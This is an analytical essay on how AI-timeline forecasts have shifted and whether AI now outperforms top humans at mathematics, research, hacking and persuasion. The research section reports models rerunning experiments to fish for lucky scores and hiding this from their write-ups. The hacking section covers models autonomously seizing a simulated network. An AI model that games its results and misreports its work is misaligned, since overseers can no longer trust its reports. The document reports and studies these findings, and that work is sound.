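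But differing definitions don't explain all of the spread. The superforecasters' median probability was 3.75 percent for transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as 15 percent growth by that year. Their median for the same growth by 2100 was only 3 percent, even though that allowed thirty more years. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100.

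The wording of the AGI questions mattered in a similar way. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, but when asked whether AGI would arise within the next 50 years, about 38 percent agreed. In the tournament, they had given a 20.5 percent chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. They rated this more likely than AGI itself by 2070, which is odd, though Bostrom may have a lower standard for AGI than the one used in the survey. Hadshar found that direct questions about AGI produced longer timelines than indirect ones.

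### The same definition, different forecasters

If definitions were the main reason for disagreement, people using the same definition should give similar odds. Five sets of forecasts used Beckstead's definition of AGI or a very similar one. One came from Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members include Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's invited reviewers.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2043 (%) | AGI by 2070 (%) | AGI by 2100 (%) |
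|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, September 2022 | 20 | – | 60 |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | 32 | – | 73 |
| Tournament superforecasters, late 2022 to early 2023 | – | 13 | – |
| Tournament experts, late 2022 to early 2023 | – | 25 | – |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, May 2023 | 12 | 40 | 60 |

The two superforecaster groups' forecasts for 2070 differ by a factor of three, a larger ratio than the one between APS systems and AGI within the Good Judgment project. People answering the tournament survey had no reward for accuracy and no discussion, and most had many other questions to think about. The Good Judgment panel had worked through an argument about AI in detail and updated its forecasts some months later. It may also have attracted people with more interest in AI. It isn't possible to tell which of these differences mattered most, but together they seem to have moved the forecast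 at least as much as the change from APS systems to AGI did.

Samotsvety (2022) also used APS systems as a milestone, under the name "APS-AI". Its members gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came before APS-AI. They did not say when they expected APS-AI to arrive. But a takeover of this kind would presumably need an APS system, so they must have thought APS systems by 2100 were at least 25 percent likely, on the same assumption. Individual answers on takeover went as high as 91.5 percent, and whoever gave that figure must have been nearly certain of APS systems this century.

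Several of the group's members had close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, so the group was not a random sample of good forecasters. The five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 26 percent, compared with 32 percent for all eleven. The difference is small, and the five were slightly more confident than the full group that AGI would arrive by 2100.

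In January 2023 the group forecast AGI again, now defined as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5 percent for general knowledge who could also consult experts. Samotsvety (2023) gave such a system a 31 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. Four months earlier, under its previous definition, the group had given AGI a 32 percent chance by 2042.

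Samotsvety attributed the change to further thought, time spent with the latest AI systems and news of investment in them. It described the two forecasts as similar and did not list the new definition among the reasons. But passing a conversation test is a much narrower achievement than transforming the economy, so the new definition may explain some of the change, even though Samotsvety told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

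### Do superforecasters have any special skill here?

Superforecasters earned the name mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledges that nobody has tested them on horizons of fifty years. Their usual method may also work less well for AI. They can start a forecast of an election or a border war from how often similar events have happened, but the arrival of APS systems has no obvious set of past cases. Hadshar adds that there is little evidence that their advantage carries over to technical subjects or unprecedented events.

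One participant in the tournament said their group had barely argued, and thought outsiders overestimated how much work went into the forecasts. Lifland gave Samotsvety's combined forecasts more weight than those of superforecasters in general, while admitting to bias. But Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions that resolved within twelve months, so the same objection about long horizons applies.

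The best reply is that the alternatives are no better tested. Experts in the relevant field were about as accurate as superforecasters on the tournament questions that have resolved so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. A good short-run record therefore does little to help us choose between someone who says 5 percent and someone who says 90 percent.

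Superforecasters might still be useful as outsiders. They have less reason than AI researchers to believe that AI is about to change everything, and may be less prone to groupthink. Beckstead wanted some of them to check the Future Fund's prize decisions as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people", though he accepted that their proven skill was in forecasting shorter-term events.

Carlsmith also suggested that good forecasters may be better than others at weighing considerations, and that this skill may not show in their written arguments. That would be a reason to take their forecasts seriously even when the written case looks ordinary. The reason would be stronger if such forecasters tended to agree, but the 21 who worked alone on the timelines premise gave answers from 5 to 91.5 percent.

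## How have the forecasters revised their views since?

Carlsmith and his twelve reviewers all gave probabilities for the timelines premise in the original exchange, but none of them appears to have published a second one. Only Good Judgment's superforecasters answered the same question twice, and their median rose from 67.5 to 80 percent. Carlsmith has revised his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and a few reviewers have published dates for other milestones. Most of those dates are in the near future, and the most recently published are nearer still, although in 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later before moving them much earlier in 2026.

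### From 5 percent to more than 10

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 had risen from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner. He did not revise his 65 percent estimate that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, or any of the other five probabilities.

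He explained the change in 2023. Soon after releasing the report, he had noticed that his estimates of a 65 percent chance of APS systems and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from them implied a 7.7 percent chance of catastrophe if such systems arrived (5 divided by 65). He was in effect predicting that, faced with machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92 percent confident that things would turn out fine. When he pictured that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

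This argument is about danger, and a change in timelines alone could not have produced the new figure. If Carlsmith had become certain that APS systems would be feasible and left his other estimates alone, his overall estimate would have risen only to 7.9 percent. If he had also become certain of strong incentives to build them, it would have reached 9.9 percent. To get above 10 percent, he had to become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, such as how hard it is to make the systems safe or whether people could correct a failure in time. He may also have changed his mind about timelines, but he doesn't say so in the explanation.

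He also wrote that the language models of 2022 and 2023 were not very surprising given his considered beliefs, since he already expected fast improvement, but his gut reaction changed when he used them. This fits with his timelines having stayed roughly the same.

The closest thing to a later statement on the premise came in March 2023, when Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, wrote that he thought it "more likely than not" that creating and deploying powerful AI agents would become possible and affordable within his lifetime. That wording is compatible with a probability of either 65 or 95 percent, and it changes the deadline from 2070 to the end of his life.

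### How much should a forecaster expect to move?

Carlsmith's explanation included a rule for revising probabilities. A person should never think their probability for something has more than a 1-in-x chance of later rising x-fold. For example, they should give it at most a 50 percent chance of ever doubling and at most a 10 percent chance of rising tenfold.

The reason is that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later. Suppose someone gives an event a 10 percent chance but thinks there is an even chance that next year's evidence will raise their estimate to 30 percent. Even if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero, the average would be 15 percent, so they should be at least at 15 percent already. More generally, if the chance of an x-fold rise is q, the average is at least qx times the starting probability. The average can't exceed the starting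 probability, so q can be at most 1/x.

The rule assumes that people trust their later judgement. A nervous flyer who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once the plane takes off has no reason to raise it now. Carlsmith thought that his later judgement about AI would usually be better because he would have seen more.

A forecaster who started at 10 percent on the timelines premise, like Wallace, should have given at most about a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 99 percent. The limit is about 25 percent for someone who started at 25, like Aschenbrenner, and about 66 percent for Carlsmith. The limit on the chance of reaching near certainty is roughly the original forecast, because a person becomes nearly certain mostly in cases where the predicted event happens.

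A careful forecaster who starts at 10 percent should end up near certainty about one time in ten, so such a move doesn't prove bad reasoning. It does need strong evidence, with observations about 900 times as likely if APS systems become feasible by 2070 as if they don't. Seeing somebody build one would easily be enough, but a run of impressive chatbots might not be. If several forecasters who gave low probabilities all make this move together, that counts as one surprise, because they were all forecasting the same event.

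A consistent forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of a revision. Carlsmith, borrowing from the AI researcher Katja Grace, imagined people in a boat who think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is 8 percent. If a sign that would have ruled out a waterfall doesn't appear, the risk rises to 10 percent, as they mostly expected. In the same way, someone with Carlsmith's 2021 numbers should have expected their overall estimate to drift from 5 percent towards 8 as APS systems came to look more feasible. That drift alone does not explain the rise past 10 percent.

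By his own rule, Carlsmith should have thought it less than 50 percent likely in 2021 that his estimate would double. He allowed that he might have received enough worrying evidence since then to justify the change. But he also thought he might simply have been wrong the first time, and that it is better to admit this than to hold a new estimate down to look consistent. A large revision can come from surprising evidence or a careless first answer, and an outsider usually can't tell which, so the rule is of limited use for judging other people's revisions.

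### Carlsmith's later writing

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, at the end of October 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help write the document that sets out Claude's character and values. *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research organisation Forethought, describes him as still working at Anthropic on Claude's constitution. He says he speaks only for himself when he writes about AI, but he now has a financial interest in an AI company, which he discusses openly.

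In the post, Carlsmith gave no date for APS systems and no new odds on them. But he put a "double-digit" probability on the technology being built by companies like Anthropic destroying humanity's future, which matches the 2022 revision. He described his new job as work for a time when leading models "start to reach increasingly superhuman levels of capability", and he wrote of "increasingly dangerous and superhuman AI agents". He probably would not have changed jobs to prepare for such agents if he expected them to be decades away. But he also hoped that AI might turn out to be more normal, at least in the near term.

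After joining Anthropic, Carlsmith argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a wiser civilisation would slow down "as we start to approach transformatively powerful systems". The wording places those systems in the future. It doesn't settle what he thinks about APS systems, because an AI model could meet his 2021 definition well before it was powerful enough to transform the world.

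### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Two of the reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, have gone on to make forecasting AI their work. They now work together at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts. The group doesn't use the term APS. Its milestones are about replacing people at particular kinds of work:

- an *automated coder*, which an AI company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers
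- a *superhuman AI researcher*, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI
- a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The middle milestone is the closest to Carlsmith's capability standard. It requires AI to outdo the best people at scientific research, which is on his list of tasks that confer power, and to do the research without them. Such an AI would also have to plan its work, but the definition doesn't specify whether it would understand the effects of gaining or losing power. The third milestone requires much more than the APS standard does, because it covers nearly every field.

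In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they finished. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication but that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because the possible arrival dates have a long tail that extends far into the future but can't extend much earlier than the present.

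Their forecasts then moved later again, before turning round.

| When forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | APS systems feasible | median 2030 | 65% by 2070 |
| With the 2025 scenario | Superhuman coder | – | median 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | median late 2029 | median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | median mid 2028 | median mid 2030 |
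| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The superhuman coder in the second row is a slightly stronger version of the automated coder. Lifland's median moved about two years later, from 2030 to early 2032, even though the automated coder, the newer milestone, was if anything easier to reach. The November figures are for a harder milestone than the April figures but still give an earlier date.

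The first shift towards earlier dates came from new estimates of how fast AI was improving and how capable an automated coder would need to be. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need to manage at 80 percent reliability, from three years of a person's work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

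By August the forecasters had become uneasy about relying on task length, because nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation. The AI Futures Project therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. On those figures, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Methods based on task length and on company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would provide, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that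 they might have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

Before the August update, the group was not consistent about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Since then, it has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. This brings its forecasts closer to Carlsmith's premise, which is about what people could build, but makes them harder to compare with the group's earlier figures.

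The large revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of the group's forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

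Forecasters should usually revise their views substantially when something happens that their model rated at less than 4 percent. Such an event is also a sign that the model was overconfident, and the group could not confidently identify where it had gone wrong. The new dates depend heavily on one report about one company, and partly on a guess about what caused the acceleration. The group published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, so the case for 2027 in particular is less secure than the case for the next two years.

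Others who saw the same evidence moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was a little below 50 percent. He also complained that much of this revision should have come months earlier, because METR had mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. Carlsmith had described making the same mistake himself, by waiting to see something up close before taking it seriously.

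Later in November the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) summarised their forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20 percent, and his median for full automation was 2040. That is still thirty years before 2070, so they could both still think the timelines premise very likely true despite disagreeing strongly about the 2020s.

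Kokotajlo and Lifland must now be well above their original estimates of 77 and 65 percent, although neither seems to have given a new figure. Kokotajlo's dates have changed less than the headlines suggest. His 2021 median for APS systems was 2030, and over five years his expectations for comparable milestones have stayed within a few years of that. Lifland's original answer gave no median date, so it is harder to say how much his dates have changed.

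### Aschenbrenner, Thorstad and the others

Aschenbrenner, who gave 25 percent in 2021, has probably changed his view the most. He later worked at OpenAI, and in June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He extrapolated growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and expected models to be able to do an AI researcher's work, acting as agents as well as answering questions.

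He did not revisit the APS definition, so the two forecasts can't be compared directly. Still, it would be strange to expect machines that can run research projects within three years and yet think it unlikely that anyone could build an APS system in the following four decades. He could in principle hold both views if he thought strategic awareness would lag behind other abilities even after very capable AI arrived in 2027. If his probability for APS is now 90 percent, then by Carlsmith's rule, in 2021 he should have seen at most a 28 percent chance of ending up there, which would make the change surprising but not extraordinary.

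Thorstad moved the other way on the risk of catastrophe, but this doesn't affect his 75 percent estimate on timelines. By 2023, according to Carlsmith, he thought even his estimate of 0.00002 percent for catastrophe was too high, and doubted that anyone could estimate the risk sensibly. Under the rule, someone at 0.00002 percent should give at most a 0.01 percent chance to ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 0.2 percent.

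Soares gave the timelines premise 85 percent in 2021. His best-known later work, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about what would happen if people built superintelligence, and its argument does not depend on when they do. Garfinkel, Nanda, Tarsney, Levinstein and Wallace do not seem to have given later figures for the premise, and nobody can trace the later views of the two anonymous reviewers.

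The published revisions are a poor guide to how the group as a whole has moved, because the people who have given new dates are those who chose to work on AI forecasting or write about it at length, and such people are more likely to find the subject urgent. Updates from Wallace and Garfinkel would be the most interesting, since their odds were low, but they have not publicly said whether they would still give 10 and 30 percent.

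### The expert panel of 2026

A broader group is more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

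Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so quoting "AGI by 2050" as the experts' even-odds forecast overstates the odds they gave. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does arrive this century gives a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

In most respects, the milestone is much harder to meet than the definition of an APS system. An APS system could be a secret military project that outperforms the best hackers and does nothing else well. To meet the milestone, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. For the forecast, AGI counts as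 having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees that it has.

The panel's bar is lower than Carlsmith's in one respect. He required performance above the best humans, while the panel requires only the 90th percentile. An AI that was very good at every office job could meet the panel's definition without strictly having advanced capability in his sense. But an AI that reached this level in every occupation would almost certainly be well beyond the best people in a few of them, so the panel would probably give APS systems odds at least as high as those it gives AGI.

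In May 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070, which is lower than the new panel's roughly 60 percent by 2065. The difference doesn't show a revision, because the forecasters and the definition both changed. The only long-range question that the institute reported asking the same people twice was how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most panellists who answered both times changed their forecast by a point or less, while 15 percent raised it by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by that much.

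The gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project is too large for definitions to explain. AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything is a harder target than the panel's AGI, yet Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about 20 percent for the easier target by 2039. Timing explains some of the difference, since the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But the panel had long been more conservative than people close to the AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that the great majority of its forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. It also found that the experts disagreed with each other about as much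 as each was uncertain, so the median hides a wide range of views.

One of the panel's short-range forecasts may prove too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected the record to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2028. If the panel underestimated progress on a measure it could check within weeks, it may well move its 2050 date earlier too, although progress on software tasks does not show that AI will soon do every office job.

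## Does AI now outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power?

AI now outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. It has settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and in text conversations it changes people's minds more than champion debaters do. It can take over a well-protected simulated company network without help, although it is unclear how the best human hackers would do on the same test. In engineering and open-ended research, AI does long stretches of skilled work but still fails at things that good professionals manage. There is very little direct evidence about how well it does at business, military or political strategy.

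Carlsmith's capability condition also requires almost full automation, and whether AI achieves that often depends on how broadly the task is defined. For example, a program that could prove any theorem it was given would automate proving, but people would still have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. Settling even a few open problems in a year would be very good for a human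 mathematician.

The number of manuscripts is weaker evidence than it looks, since some problems stay open only because few people have worked on them. Two later results don't have this weakness. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. There are efficient ways to calculate the determinant, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Another complexity theorist, Lance Fortnow (2026),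 in *VP ≠ VNP*, considered the result the field's most important of the year so far.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem, which is also decades old. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space) maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself. The answer is no, and the paper constructs an operator that doesn't. An internal Claude model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

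These models have not competed directly with leading mathematicians, but the history of the problems provides a comparison, because the best people in the field had decades to find a proof and did not. This is better evidence than test scores, which are no longer informative anyway. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its flagship model, reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

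Automation is less complete. The models found the proofs with little help, but people chose the problems and still have to read many of the results. Only about 45 percent of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer could check, as the Xena Project (2026), which promotes computer-checked mathematics, noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. None of these results test whether the models can invent concepts or decide which questions deserve attention, as mathematicians do.

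A sceptic could also object that a theorem about permanents gives nobody much power. Carlsmith lists "scientific research", but he presumably meant the kind that leads to new technology. The evidence on whether skill at proofs carries over to such research is much more mixed.

### Scientific research

The most careful tests outside mathematics measure AI's ability to do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, further computing credits, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

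Both authors rejected what they read, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but its judgement was poor. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

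Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already come up with their own answers to the questions. Blind review is inconsistent too. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. The comparison was also uneven, because the human authors had spent months on the questions and the agent had only six days. It shows that the agent fell well short of good professional work, but not how well those professionals would have done in the same time.

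In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion using a numerical measure. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

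GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models disclosed little or none of this in their write-ups, so the researchers had to check every result. Such checking reduces the work saved by automating research.

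Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper during training, and they still didn't fully match it. They seem to have had trouble both thinking of good ideas and carrying them out. The test is hard, though, because Epoch AI compared two AI attempts with one human idea already known to have worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail.

AI does much better when success has a clear measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception and flattery, and their methods were scored on public benchmarks. The best AI methods outperformed those of twenty-eight experienced researchers, who worked on the same benchmarks for up to eight hours. Giving the agents the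 humans' ideas at the start didn't help. The study doesn't show what the best specialists could do in a month.

An agent can also carry out research from start to finish without doing it well. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty low. These ratings are rough because nobody had calibrated the reviewers against human decisions. Still, the agent came close to fully automating the task while performing well below the best humans, which is the reverse of the situation in mathematics.

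METR's latest tests suggest that the weakness persists in newer models. The tests appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). In two tasks that call for judgement, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers and scored philosophical arguments. The researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

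In AI research, AI is better than experienced people at improving a metric that a computer can calculate, but still worse than good professionals at deciding what to study and when a result is good enough. All of this evidence comes from research done on computers, so we can infer little from it about sciences that require growing cells or building apparatus.

### Hacking

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and both Astra models did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

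This was fast progress, since no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. According to gentic.news, Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to beat it.

Several conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, which is reasonable in a test of capability. More importantly, no defenders were watching the network and responding, whereas real attackers have to avoid or outlast them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so the result doesn't show that they could have got that far from outside.

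The bigger gap is that nobody seems to have published results for a leading human team on the harder network. The 20-hour estimate is for one expert on an easier one. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra is almost certainly far cheaper than such a team. But the best hackers may be able to get into systems that the models can't, and the most skilled of them probably work for governments that have no reason to take part in a public test.

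Results on harder benchmarks don't settle whether AI outperforms the best humans at hacking. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 percent on another benchmark, ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, pointed out that it scored only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, there are many problems that Astra can't solve, but without scores for expert humans, the 140 unsolved challenges in Irregular's set don't show that people would do better.

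The institute said its result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. This standard is close to Carlsmith's requirement for automation. It does not require a model to be better than the best human hackers, although a model that fully met it would have few human rivals.

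### Persuasion

The best direct comparison between AI and leading humans is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

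The table gives the average shift in agreement, compared with that of participants who had a neutral chat on a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Number | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
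| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

Every human debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by about 4 points. No individual did better than the AI average, and the best individual scored an estimated 9.9 points, against the AI's 13.9 in the same experiments.

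AI won mainly by writing more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

Carlsmith's condition is about performance, so the AI's advantage counts even if it comes from typing fast enough to fit three times as many claims into a conversation. That lead might shrink or disappear in speech, where nobody can deliver 294 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than debaters, and that people may respond differently to someone they already trust.

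In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, though the stakes were small.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. AI was still ahead on policy views, but a lead of 1.5 points is much less useful to a political campaign than one of five or six.

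A different kind of experiment casts doubt on how much influence this skill brings. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a study of 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

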